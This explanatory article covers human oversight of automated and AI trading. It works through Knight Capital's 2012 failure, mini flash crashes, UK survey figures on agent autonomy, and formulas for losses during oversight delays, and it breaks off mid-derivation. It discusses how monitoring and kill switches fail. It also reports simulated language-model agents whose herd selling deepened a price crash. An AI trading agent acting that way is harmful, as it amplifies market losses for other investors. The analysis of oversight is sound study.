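# Human Oversight and Machine Speed in AI-Run Trading

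## How automated markets work and how much autonomy AI has in them

Automated trading is the buying and selling of shares, bonds, currencies and other assets by software. On most large exchanges, programs now handle minute-to-minute trading by choosing prices and quantities, sending orders, and cancelling or changing them when market conditions change. People write these programs, set their limits and monitor them. The fastest programs react to new information within microseconds (millionths of a second), while a person needs seconds to notice a problem and often minutes or hours to understand and fix it. The oversight delay is the time from the start of a problem until a human correction takes effect in the market, and a faulty program can keep trading throughout.

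An autonomous trading agent is software that chooses and sends orders without a person approving each one. The term includes short programs that follow fixed rules as well as systems built on large language models, the kind of AI that underlies chatbots. The two differ greatly in speed and in how far firms trust them, but people often don't distinguish between them when discussing "AI trading".

### The order book

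Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a running list of offers that nobody has yet accepted. A trader willing to wait names a price, for example "buy 400 shares at $9.99 or less". If no seller accepts that price, the offer stays in the book as a resting order until someone trades with it or its owner cancels it. A trader in a hurry sends a market order, which trades at once with the best-priced resting orders on the other side. Here is an invented order book for a share worth about $10.

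| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| $10.03 | | 1,000 |
| $10.02 | | 700 |
| $10.01 | | 500 |
| $9.99 | 400 | |
| $9.98 | 600 | |
| $9.97 | 1,000 | |
| $9.95 | 2,000 | |

The spread is the gap between the best buying price ($9.99) and the best selling price ($10.01), here two cents. Depth is the quantity that traders are offering to buy or sell near those prices. This book has buy orders for 2,000 shares within two cents of the best buying price.

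Suppose an investor now sends a market order to sell 2,500 shares. The first 400 sell at $9.99, the next 600 at $9.98 and the next 1,000 at $9.97. There are no buyers at $9.96, so the last 500 sell at $9.95. The investor receives $24,929, or about $9.97 a share, which is $46 less than if all the shares had sold at $9.99. The best buying price is now $9.95, the spread has widened from two cents to six, and the midpoint between the best prices has dropped from $10.00 to $9.98, even though nothing about the company has changed.

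If other traders immediately place new buy orders in the gap, the price may recover almost at once. If a second order to sell 2,500 shares arrives before they do, 1,500 shares sell to the remaining buyers at $9.95, and the other 1,000 have no listed buyer. The exchange's computers can process both sales in far less time than a person needs to read the first one on a screen.

Most of the orders that refill the gap come from liquidity providers, also known as market makers, who keep offers to buy and sell open so that others can trade at once. A market maker that buys at $9.99 and sells the same share at $10.01 earns the two-cent spread. However, buyers and sellers seldom arrive in equal numbers. If one market maker had placed all the buy orders at $9.99 and $9.98 in the table, the large sale would have left it with 1,000 shares, bought for $9,984. This net position is its inventory. Selling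 the shares immediately at $9.95 would bring in $9,950, a loss of $34. It could instead offer them at a higher price and wait for a buyer, but the price might fall further in the meantime.

### Trading against a price move, and with it

The market maker in the example bought while the price was falling. This is counter-cyclical trading, which means buying as prices fall and selling as they rise. Pro-cyclical trading is the reverse. Neither term means much without a stated time period. A trader is counter-cyclical over a given period if the price and the trader's position changed in opposite directions, and pro-cyclical if they changed in the same direction.

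The same trader can be counter-cyclical over a second and pro-cyclical over a day. Suppose a market maker holds 3,000 shares at 10 a.m., when the price is $10.00. A burst of selling takes the price to $9.95 within a second, and the market maker buys 1,000 shares on the way down, which is counter-cyclical. Bad news keeps arriving, and the market maker does not want a large holding in a falling share, so it sells gradually until it holds nothing at 4 p.m., when the price is $9.60. Over the day it was pro-cyclical, because its position fell by 3,000 shares while the price fell by 40 cents, even though it may have bought from urgent sellers during many individual seconds. Whether it appears to have steadied the price or helped push it down depends on the period examined.

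### Fixed rules, learned policies and language models

In *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), Hui Gong of University College London divides the history of financial automation into algorithmic finance, machine-learning finance and agentic finance. Gong distinguishes them mainly by how much of the work the software does: early systems automated a narrow rule or a single prediction, while recent ones link many steps, from gathering information to placing the trade. Sorting automated traders by how they decide on an order is more useful for questions of speed and supervision.

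A fixed-rule algorithm follows instructions that a person wrote in advance. A simple market-making rule might keep a buy order one cent below the midpoint and a sell order one cent above it, lower both prices by one cent for every 1,000 shares in inventory, and stop buying at 5,000 shares. Lowering both prices makes the next sale more likely and the next purchase less likely, which brings the inventory back down. The arithmetic is simple, and firms run it on specialised hardware close to the exchange's machines, so they can turn new information into a new order within microseconds. High-frequency trading (HFT), automated trading that depends on reacting within milliseconds or less and holds positions briefly, mostly uses programs like this. Their designers can usually work out what a program will do in a given situation, but they may not have imagined every situation that will arise.

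The designer of a reinforcement-learning agent specifies a goal, and the agent finds a rule for pursuing it by trial and error. The agent observes the state of the market and its own inventory, chooses an action such as a pair of prices, and receives a numerical reward, perhaps its profit minus a penalty for holding too much stock. Over many thousands of practice rounds, on past data or in a simulated market, it adjusts its behaviour towards whatever earned more reward. The result is a policy, a mathematical function that turns each market situation into an action. Training may take hours or days, but a small finished policy can compute an action in microseconds or milliseconds. A large one takes longer, and designers often have the agent act only once every few seconds or minutes. Because no person wrote the resulting rule, its behaviour in an unfamiliar market is harder to predict than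 that of a fixed-rule algorithm.

Language-model agents are the newest kind and by far the slowest. Each is a large language model connected to tools, such as a news feed, a price database and a program that can send orders. It can read a company announcement, write out its reasoning and choose a trade that nobody planned for, which neither of the older kinds can do. But it produces its reasoning piece by piece, so a decision takes seconds at best, or minutes if the agent reads several documents first. That is too slow for updating quotes in a fast market. Some designs add further steps. Gong cites TradingAgents, which divides the work among separate analyst, trader and risk-management agents.

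A slow AI agent can pass its decisions to a fast trading program. A language-model agent might misread a headline, decide after thirty seconds to sell 2,500 shares, and hand the task to a fixed-rule program that completes the sale before anyone has checked the headline. The decision took long enough that a person could have caught the mistake if the firm had arranged for someone to look. Gong counts this link between decision and execution among the features that matter most for the wider market, more so than the model's intelligence alone. The argument is theoretical, but the example suggests why it is plausible.

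### Who approves an order

Firms supervise trading software in two basic ways. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. A language-model agent might draft an order to sell 20,000 shares and explain its reasons, but the order goes to the exchange only after a trader has read and approved it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. For example, a market-making algorithm changes its quotes hundreds of times a second while a supervisor monitors its inventory and profits. The supervisor can use a kill switch to cancel all its open orders and stop it from sending new ones. Firms can combine the two approaches, for example by letting software send small orders by itself and requiring approval for large ones.

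Some strategies trade too fast for a person to approve each order. If a market maker's trader took even two seconds to approve each price change, its offers would be out of date for two seconds after every piece of news, and faster traders would take the mispriced ones. Fast rule-based trading has therefore run for many years with people on the loop at most. They approve the program, its limits and the decision to switch it on, but not its individual orders. Gong points out that long before language-model agents existed, research had established that automated traders changed the supply of liquidity, how prices form and the size of price swings within the day.

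Human approval of every action was already unrealistic for high-frequency market makers, and the same problem now arises with newer AI systems. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants at three roundtables it held with banks and insurers in late 2025 said AI agents cast doubt on the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around what a system does. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, went further in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, which covered shopping and payments as well as trading. She called it unrealistic to rely on human approval for everything an agent does.

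### How much autonomy firms give AI agents

The most detailed recent figures come from the UK. On 26 October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), their fourth survey of the subject. *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), from the technology news site DIGIT, reports that 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and that 105 of them completed the full survey, which contained the detailed questions about agents.

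Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The same share, 80%, had agents that support human decisions, 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, able to start and complete actions with little real-time human involvement. These shares add up to more than 100% because one firm can run several kinds. The most common agents were tools for office productivity and for writing code. At most 9% of firms used agents to execute trades or planned to within a year, and the same was true of initiating payments and of approving outcomes for customers.

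Two per cent of the 105 firms is about two firms, and 9% is about nine, so a handful of different answers would have changed these percentages noticeably. The firms also described themselves, so one may have reported "predefined rules" where another would have reported "broad autonomy" for a similar system. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the results describe the firms that took part and not the whole sector. Some summaries omit the base of the percentages. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) gives the 80% as a share of "survey respondents", which a reader could easily take to mean all 196. The 80% is also not a settled figure for finance in general, since a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance put the share of finance firms using agentic AI at 52%, according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals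 new rules to govern agentic AI*.

The sample includes firms with large trading desks and firms that may have none. Firms that hardly trade have little reason to plan for agents that execute trades, so the 9% may understate interest among firms that trade heavily. AI use is also concentrated in a few firms. Lewis Silkin notes that the ten largest users among the respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported, and for 62% of those that firms rated as highly important. A count of firms gives the smallest insurer the same weight as the largest bank, so it is a poor guide to how much of the market's activity agents could one day handle.

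The 2026 figure of 2% doesn't show whether autonomy has grown since the 2024 survey, because it is a share of firms and the 2024 figure is a share of AI uses. About one in 50 uses in the 2024 survey, coincidentally also 2%, involved fully autonomous decisions, and 55% involved some automated decision-making, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*.

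Other evidence also suggests that large institutions are holding back. Breeden said that trading firms mostly kept autonomous AI to lower-risk tasks such as research, although she thought this could change quickly. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relaying a Financial Times report, named JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater as firms that do not let AI decide trades by itself. Human traders quoted in St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026) pointed to the danger of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships. These traders have an obvious interest in that answer, but they may still be right.

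This caution applies only to the newer AI agents. For years, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs have run algorithms that split clients' orders and send the pieces to exchanges without anyone approving each one, so a ban on letting "AI" decide trades does not apply to that software. Trading without a person's approval is routine in fast markets, and the 2% figure does not measure how much of it happens.

The survey raises doubts about whether firms monitor their AI systems closely enough for such arrangements to work. Although 94% of the 105 firms had firm-wide AI policies or standards, DIGIT reports that only around half carried out ongoing monitoring of their AI systems. According to Lewis Silkin, 77% of firms relied on deep technical knowledge of the systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for systems bought from outside. These figures cover all uses of AI, most of them outside trading.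 Still, a firm that checks an agent thoroughly before launch but rarely afterwards may not notice when it goes wrong.

Small investors may use trading agents before the trading desks at big institutions do. In a press release promoting its own study, the research company Corporate Insight (2026) describes features from the brokers Public and eToro as early forms of semi-autonomous trade execution for consumers. The release is weak evidence of how many people use these features or how much autonomy the agents have. Gong expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents working as supervised assistants, as monitors, and as execution tools with fixed limits.

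## Why human correction arrives late

To stop a faulty trading program, a person has to detect the problem, diagnose its cause, decide what to do, get the authority to do it, and act. The total time these steps take is the oversight delay. A firm whose staff notice a problem immediately can still take most of an hour to stop it, yet discussions of machine speed tend to focus on detection.

### The five steps

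Suppose a trading program starts buying the same share repeatedly after a software change. The times in this example are invented. A supervisor notices the growing position after 20 seconds. She needs ten minutes to trace the fault to the software change, and another two to choose between repairing the program and switching it off. Her firm does not let her switch off a program that serves clients, so she spends five minutes reaching a manager who can. Sending the instruction takes ten seconds. The whole process takes 17 minutes and 30 seconds, of which noticing the problem and sending the instruction take only 30 seconds.

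Better tools help most with those 30 seconds. An alarm on position size could cut detection to under a second, and a single button could do nearly the same for the final step, but together they would save less than 3% of the delay. A screen that shows which program built up each position can also shorten part of the diagnosis, although someone still has to work out which of several possible explanations is true. The time needed to decide and obtain authority depends mainly on the firm's own rules.

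Changing the order of the steps shortens the delay most. If the firm tells its staff in advance to disconnect any program whose position passes a certain size and look for the cause afterwards, nobody needs to diagnose the problem, deliberate or phone a manager first. The delay in the example drops to about 30 seconds, but the firm will sometimes shut down a program that was working properly.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

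Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in one morning. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying those findings.

The fault lay in a program called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight was adding code to SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that began on 1 August 2012. The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. It reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it once it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere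 in the program and did not retest Power Peg. Knight's technicians installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and one technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

The first signs came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when Knight began processing orders for pre-market trading. An internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in. The market opened at 9:30, so the firm had about 89 minutes to find the missed server.

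After the open, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the same orders switched on Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending orders after filling the originals. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

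Senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in one internal account at the open. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen did not display limits, raised no alarms, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these had come from. The technology team looked for the cause while SMARS stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This reactivated Power Peg on those servers too, and more customer orders set off the same fault.

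The SEC did not time the five steps separately, but its findings put rough bounds on them.

| Step | Time at Knight | What would have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Staff saw the positions at the open, but nobody acted on the emails in the 89 minutes before it | Alerts that a named person must answer |
| Diagnosing | Up to about 45 minutes | A check comparing the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it |
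| Deciding | Part of the same 45 minutes | A written rule on when to disconnect |
| Obtaining authority | Part of the same 45 minutes, if staff needed it | Naming in advance who may disconnect |
| Acting | Part of the same 45 minutes, including a repair that spread the fault | A switch that cuts SMARS off from the exchanges |

These times come from one failure at one firm. The 45 minutes is probably long for this kind of failure, because a firm that disconnects a faulty program within two minutes is unlikely to become the subject of an SEC order. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Such guidance could have removed most of the delay without anyone reacting faster.

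### Price moves that end within two seconds

Even a well-drilled supervisor who disconnects a program in 30 seconds is too late for some events. The market-data company Nanex defined a mini flash crash as at least ten price changes in the same direction, up or down, that move a share by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues used this definition in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013) and counted 18,520 such events in US shares between 2006 and 2011. They argued that the market had shifted abruptly from a mixture of people and machines to an all-machine phase, in which algorithms reacting to one another could move a price before any person could take part.

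Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, responded to an earlier version of that paper and blamed the rules that govern how orders are routed between exchanges. US shares trade on many exchanges at once, and a trader must respect the best price on each exchange but not the prices behind it. An intermarket sweep order lets a trader trade immediately on one chosen exchange, provided the trader also sends orders to take the best-priced offers on the others.

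In a hypothetical market, exchanges A and B each have a buyer for 500 shares at $10.00. The next buyer on A wants 500 at $9.90, while the next on B wants 5,000 at $9.99. A trader with 1,500 shares to sell sends 500 to B and the other 1,000 to A, accepting whatever prices A's buyers offer. The last 500 sell on A for $9.90, even though a buyer on B was offering nine cents more. The price on A drops 1% almost instantly, without any algorithm reacting to another.

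Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 events from four unusually volatile months in 2008 and 2010. They attributed 68% to sweep orders and 5% to exchanges forwarding orders automatically, and left the rest unclassified. The average event lasted 413 milliseconds. In one, on 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% over 58 trades in under 400 milliseconds, then recovered immediately. The last 57 of those trades were marked as sweep orders.

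Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, also tested whether these events come from algorithms reacting to each other's trades or from single large orders. Algorithms reacting to each other should move the best available price in many small steps, whereas one large order should move it in a single jump. Among 5,529 events in the shares of large US companies in 2007 and 2008, about 60% contained a market order that moved the best price by at least 0.5% on its own. The timestamps were accurate only to one second, which is a serious weakness when the events last 1.5 seconds or less. However, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found similar jumps in data from 2014 and 2021 with much finer timestamps. They suggest that many events begin when traders cancel resting orders and leave gaps in the order book, so that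 the next market order moves the price a long way.

This evidence counts against a chain of small algorithmic trades as the main cause. It does not show that people caused the events, because software can also cancel orders, send large orders and use sweep orders, and the data did not identify who was trading. The cause matters to a regulator choosing between changing the routing rules and restricting algorithms, but it makes little difference to a supervisor, because the price finishes moving in under two seconds whatever the cause.

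These events are infrequent in any one heavily traded stock. Henrichs and colleagues counted 526 in 100 such stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, although 444 of the 2021 events were in American Airlines on a single day, when traders who had bet on a fall were forced to buy. Excluding those, the average stock had one about every 48 trading days in 2014 and every 25 in 2021. Many do not fully reverse. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter had almost recovered after one trade, while roughly 30% had recovered less than a fifth of the move by the end of the 100 trades they followed. A person can respond to what is left of the move, but by then the firm's programs have already traded during it.

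### The limits of reviewing each order

When a person must approve every order, any mistake they catch is corrected in time, because a blocked order never reaches the market. But this takes many reviewers. If an agent produces 40 orders a minute and each review takes 30 seconds, 20 reviewers must work constantly to keep up. With only ten, the backlog grows by 20 orders a minute. After ten minutes, 200 orders are waiting, and a new one will wait another ten minutes for review. Even 20 reviewers would fall behind at times, because orders come in bursts. Checking every trade at the rate Knight's faulty server produced them would have taken about 44,000 people.

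Human approval only protects against mistakes that are visible at the stage being reviewed. If Knight had reviewed only its customers' original orders, one person could have checked all 212 in 106 minutes, at 30 seconds each. That person would have correctly approved every order, because the orders were genuine and the fault arose afterwards.

Cutting each review to three seconds would reduce the number of reviewers needed from 20 to two. A reviewer can check the name of the share and the size of the order in that time, but software can do this faster and more reliably. Judging whether the trade makes sense takes longer, and that judgement is the main reason for involving a person.

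Reviewers also become less careful. Psychologists use the term vigilance decrement for the decline in attention during a long watch for rare signals, and automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Both could arise at a trading desk. Suppose one order in 1,000 is faulty. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each order sees 840 in a seven-hour day, with fewer than one faulty order on average. Someone who approved everything unread would be right 99.9% of the time and would seem as competent as a careful colleague until an expensive mistake got through. A language-model agent may make this worse, because it can justify a bad order as fluently as a good one.

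Knight's unread emails are weak evidence of this, because the messages were not alerts and the SEC did not find that anyone had the job of watching for them. Turning every such message into an alarm would create a problem with false alarms. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) discusses this problem for authorities that monitor the whole financial system. Wherever they set the threshold for a warning, they must trade missed dangers against false alarms, and the system is so complex that they would receive a very large number of warnings, most of them false. A trading desk watches far less, but its staff will still stop answering alarms that are nearly always wrong.

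### Whether human oversight is an illusion

*Illusion of Control*, a paper for a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, argues that people are too slow, and their attention too limited, to oversee AI-driven markets, so keeping a human in the loop often gives only an appearance of control. It proposes automatic safeguards instead: trading halts that adjust to conditions, limits that a firm sets on a model before approving it, and agents that monitor themselves and pass only ambiguous cases to a person. The paper draws on cognitive science, research on how people work with machines, and cases including Knight and the 2010 Flash Crash.

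The argument is plainly right for the fastest events, because no reviewer can intervene in an event that lasts 413 milliseconds. Knight supports it less well. The staff saw the positions at the open and had about 45 minutes to disconnect the server, which is a long time by human standards. They lacked a rule telling them to do so and an automatic limit that would have stopped the orders without them. The attempted repair is better evidence for the paper, because it shows people under pressure making the fault worse. But disconnecting the server would not have required the correct diagnosis that the repair did.

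Case histories of disasters are also weak evidence of how often human oversight works, because there is rarely a public record when a supervisor notices an odd position and stops a program in time. Showing that automatic safeguards do better overall would require comparing both kinds of control on the same faults and counting unnecessary shutdowns.

Sending only ambiguous cases to people would ease the throughput problem. If software cleared 39 of every 40 orders, the desk in the earlier example would have one review a minute, which one person could handle. However, the remaining cases would be the hardest, and the reviewer would not have followed the trading that led up to them, so thirty seconds per review might no longer be enough. Ambiguous cases probably also cluster in disorderly markets, when many agents face unfamiliar conditions at once, so the queue would be longest when delay does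 the most harm.

### Agents that are slower than people

Self-monitoring agents would also have to be fast, and many AI agents are not. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, timed TradingAgents, which divides its work among several language-model agents. Over five runs in its fastest configuration, with the smallest model it supports and the shortest reasoning, the median time to reach a decision was over 240 seconds. Larger models or longer reasoning would take more time. The published software recommends trades but does not send orders to a broker, so the figure excludes the time needed to trade.

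Wang and Saxena compare this four-minute delay with typical reaction times from earlier research: under 0.0001 seconds for high-frequency trading, under 0.1 seconds for algorithmic trading generally, about one second for trading within the day, and about ten seconds for strategies that hold positions for days. Four minutes is too slow for the first three types of trading. It matters less for the last, since an investor who plans to hold a share for a week loses little by buying it four minutes later in a calm market. The delay becomes dangerous when the price is falling quickly and the agent is still reasoning about the price it received at the start.

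An agent that takes four minutes to reach a decision can be fully autonomous and still slower than an alert person. The delay comes from the design. All 15 published systems that Wang and Saxena examined wait for a language model to produce its answer and for outside data to arrive, and ten also take time to pass messages between agents. A supervisor built the same way would have the same delays. During one four-minute decision, Knight's servers would have made about 355,000 more trades at their average rate.

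Speeding up the language model does not necessarily help, and can do more harm when many agents make the same bad decision. Wang and Saxena also built a simulated market in which a large sale pushed the price down by 9.2% without AI agents. They then added 400 agents that copied the measured choices of one language model, DeepSeek, which tended to sell when the price fell and its holding was losing money. The fall deepened to 17.3% when the agents made a decision every 240 seconds, and to 35.9% when they made one every 60 seconds, because they joined the selling sooner. The simulated share was thinly traded and all the agents behaved alike, so real markets may react much less.

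### Supervising strategies instead of orders

Many people in the industry would say that people should approve a strategy, test it, set its limits and watch its results, but leave individual orders to software, as firms already do in high-frequency trading. People then make their judgements at a stage when they have time. Knight Capital's technicians began installing the new code on 27 July, five days before the failure, and the SEC found that a simple second check could have revealed the missed server and prevented the failure.

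Slow supervision can also fail. Knight had reviewed its controls over the previous year without considering that SMARS might malfunction. In October 2011, one of its trading desks had mistakenly used test data to set its prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether it could stop erroneous orders from its other systems. Approving a strategy also does not guarantee that the software on every server follows it.

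Danielsson and Uthemann describe financial firms as seeking profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the remaining one, when they rush to sell risky assets before others do. An AI system with the same priorities could steady prices for years and then sell as quickly as possible in a crisis. Its supervisors would have studied it almost entirely on ordinary days. The system would have few past crises to learn from, and each differs from the last, so it is most likely to be wrong when its decisions matter most. Supervising strategies therefore works only if some limit also holds when a strategy behaves in a way nobody has seen before.

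How much a person can contribute depends largely on how long the event lasts. The table includes one more case that Wang and Saxena cite, a fake press release in 2000 that cut the value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion.

| Event | Time available | What a person could do |
|---|---|---|
| Mini flash crash | Under 1.5 seconds | Nothing until it is over |
| Selling by simulated AI agents after a false headline | About 4 minutes | Stop the agents, if a rule already allows it |
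| Fall in Emulex shares | 16 minutes | Telephone the company, though too late for many sellers |
| Knight's faulty trading | About 45 minutes | Disconnect SMARS |
| Knight's warning emails | 89 minutes | Find the missed server before the market opens |
| Installation of Knight's new code | Up to 5 days | Have a second technician check every server |
| Financial crisis at its past pace | Days or weeks | Gather information, negotiate and change policy |

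People can respond fast enough to problems that build up over hours or days, such as a model whose predictions slowly get worse or a fund that gradually becomes too dependent on one company. They are also fast enough for some of the work after a sudden event, such as when exchanges cancelled some trades later on the day of the 2010 Flash Crash. In these cases, taking ten more minutes to get the diagnosis right usually does little harm, and a hasty automatic response could do more damage than the delay.

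The timescale in the last row of the table may shrink. Danielsson and Uthemann expect that if AI systems all decide to sell, a crisis that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. Their argument is theoretical, and they say that no notable crisis has yet happened this way. If they are right, central banks, which have been able to deliberate overnight, would have about as long to act as Knight's staff did.

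## What a position is exposed to during the delay

The cost of a delay depends on the size of the firm's position, how far the price moves, and whether the program is still trading. The risk grows fairly slowly with time if the position is unwanted but no longer changing, and much faster if a faulty program keeps adding to it.

### A position that stays the same size

Volatility is the usual measure of how much a price moves. It is the standard deviation of the percentage changes over some period, normally a year. If each second's price change is independent of the last, the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up, so the variance grows in proportion to time and the standard deviation grows with its square root. For a position worth Q dollars, a volatility of σ per second and a delay of τ seconds, the standard deviation of the loss is

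Qσ√τ

An annual volatility of 20% is equivalent to about 0.8 basis points over one second, 14 over five minutes and 43 over 45 minutes, where a basis point is a hundredth of 1%. On a $100 million position, these come to about $8,000, $143,000 and $428,000. The conversion scales volatility with the square root of time and uses a year of 252 trading days of 6.5 hours each, or about 5.9 million trading seconds.

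The firm is as likely to gain as to lose, so these figures describe a range of outcomes, not an expected loss. If price changes follow a normal distribution, the loss exceeds one standard deviation about one time in six.

Square-root scaling holds up reasonably well over short periods. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, found that the variance for Apple shares stayed within 9% of strict proportionality to time between ten seconds and five minutes. This result covers only one heavily traded share, and the range tested does not extend to 45 minutes.

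### A position that keeps growing

Suppose a faulty agent adds r dollars to its position every second. The first dollar it buys is exposed to price changes for the whole delay, and the last for almost none of it.

Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, worked out the risk for an investor who sells a large holding bit by bit, and their method works equally well for a position that grows. In each short interval, the random price change acts on whatever the investor holds at that moment. The variance for the interval is therefore σ² times the square of the holding times the length of the interval, and the total is the sum over all intervals. The faulty agent holds rt dollars after t seconds. Adding up r²σ²t² from the start to time τ gives r²σ²τ³/3, and the standard deviation is the square root of that:

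rσ√(τ³/3)

Here are the results for an agent that adds $1 million a second, with the same 20% volatility.

| Delay | Standard deviation, fixed $100 million | Size of growing position | Standard deviation, growing position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $8,000 | $1 million | $50 |
| 5 minutes | $143,000 | $300 million | $0.25 million |
| 45 minutes | $428,000 | $2.7 billion | $6.7 million |

Increasing the delay from five minutes to 45 multiplies the risk of the fixed position by three and that of the growing position by 27. Halving the delay cuts the fixed position's risk by 29% and the growing position's by 65%.

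This strengthens the case for disconnecting a program first and diagnosing the fault afterwards. Suppose the firm stops the agent after five minutes but needs another 40 to decide what to do with the $300 million it has bought. The standard deviation over the full 45 minutes is about $1.2 million, compared with $6.7 million if the agent had kept buying.

The agent also pays to trade. If it buys at an average of one basis point above the midpoint, it pays $30,000 over five minutes and $270,000 over 45. The firm pays about the same again when it sells. This cost grows with rτ, the total amount bought, and unlike a random price change, it is always a loss. In Almgren and Chriss's model, faster trading gets a worse average price because it uses up the best offers, so one basis point is probably far too low for an agent buying $1 million a second.

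### Why real losses can be much larger

A 5% fall in five minutes is 500 basis points, about 35 times the formula's standard deviation of 14. If prices followed a normal distribution with 20% volatility, nobody would ever see such a fall. A $100 million position would lose $5 million, compared with a standard deviation of $143,000. The agent buying $1 million a second would lose about $7.5 million if the price fell steadily during those five minutes, because its purchases would lose 2.5% on average. If the whole fall came at the end, the agent would lose $15 million.

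The formula fails even for much smaller events. A mini flash crash, a move of 0.8% or more in 1.5 seconds, is at least 80 standard deviations at 20% volatility, yet Henrichs and colleagues found one every few weeks or months in the average heavily traded stock.

The formula fails here because prices sometimes jump. In *On Time-scaling of Risk and the Square–root–of–time Rule*, Danielsson and Zigrand found that when prices mostly move in small random steps but occasionally jump, scaling up a short-term estimate of extreme losses by the square root of time systematically understates the risk. The error grows with the length of the period, the frequency of jumps, and how extreme a loss the firm wants to guard against. They were writing about bank capital rules, which cover much longer periods than a trading fault, but a supervisor who relies on the standard deviation alone makes a similar mistake.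 Two shares can have the same standard deviation even though one is far more likely to fall 5% in a few minutes.

Volatility also clusters, so large moves tend to follow large moves. A firm that uses last year's 20% volatility during a disorderly hour may be using a third of the true figure. At 60%, the standard deviation over five minutes is 43 basis points. The 5% fall is still a move of about 12 standard deviations, so clustering explains only part of the gap.

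Even on an ordinary day, volatility is concentrated at the opening. In the 20 trading days that Vasaikar used to calibrate the study, the first 15 minutes accounted for 54% of a volatility measure that uses the range between high and low prices. If volatility had been spread evenly, each 15-minute period would have accounted for about 4%. An agent that goes wrong at the opening, as Knight Capital's did, is therefore exposed to much more volatility than the daily average.

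The third problem is that the agent's own orders move the price. Traders usually split a large order into many small ones, and researchers have repeatedly found that the whole order moves the price by roughly

c × (daily volatility) × √(Q/V)

where Q is now the size of the order, V is the day's trading volume and c is a constant, usually between 0.5 and 1. The best evidence for the square root comes from Tokyo. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) used account-level records for about 1,000 stocks over eight years, and the results supported a square root for individual stocks and for individual traders. For Apple, Vasaikar estimated c at 0.69. The public data did not identify the traders, so the study had to infer which trades belonged to the same order, and probably swept in some from other people. Correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.34.

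Suppose the faulty agent is buying a share with $10 billion in daily trading. With c between 0.34 and 0.69, its orders raise the price by 7 to 15 basis points in five minutes and by 22 to 45 basis points in 45 minutes. That is between half and all of the size of the random movement over the same periods, but it always works against the agent, which pays more as it keeps buying. If the price later falls back to where it would have been without those orders, the agent will have overpaid by about $4 million to $8 million over the 45 minutes.

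Those figures apply the law to an order far larger than those in the Apple data, which were mostly well under 1% of a day's volume. This agent buys 27% of a day's volume in 45 minutes, more than twice what the whole market would normally trade in that time. The real effect could be much larger once the agent has used up the resting orders. At Knight's average pace of about $2.5 million a second, the growing-position formula gives roughly $16 million, but the firm lost more than $460 million.

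### Corrections that overshoot

A late correction can do harm of its own. Suppose a market maker holds $100 million more inventory than it wants, and a supervisor sells the excess, which we can call x. She sells in proportion to the excess on her screen, but her information and her orders together run τ minutes behind the market. The excess then changes according to

dx/dt = −k·x(t−τ)

The left side is how fast the excess is changing now. The right side depends on the excess τ minutes ago. The correction rate k is how fast she sells relative to the displayed excess. At k = 0.5 a minute, she sells half of the displayed excess per minute.

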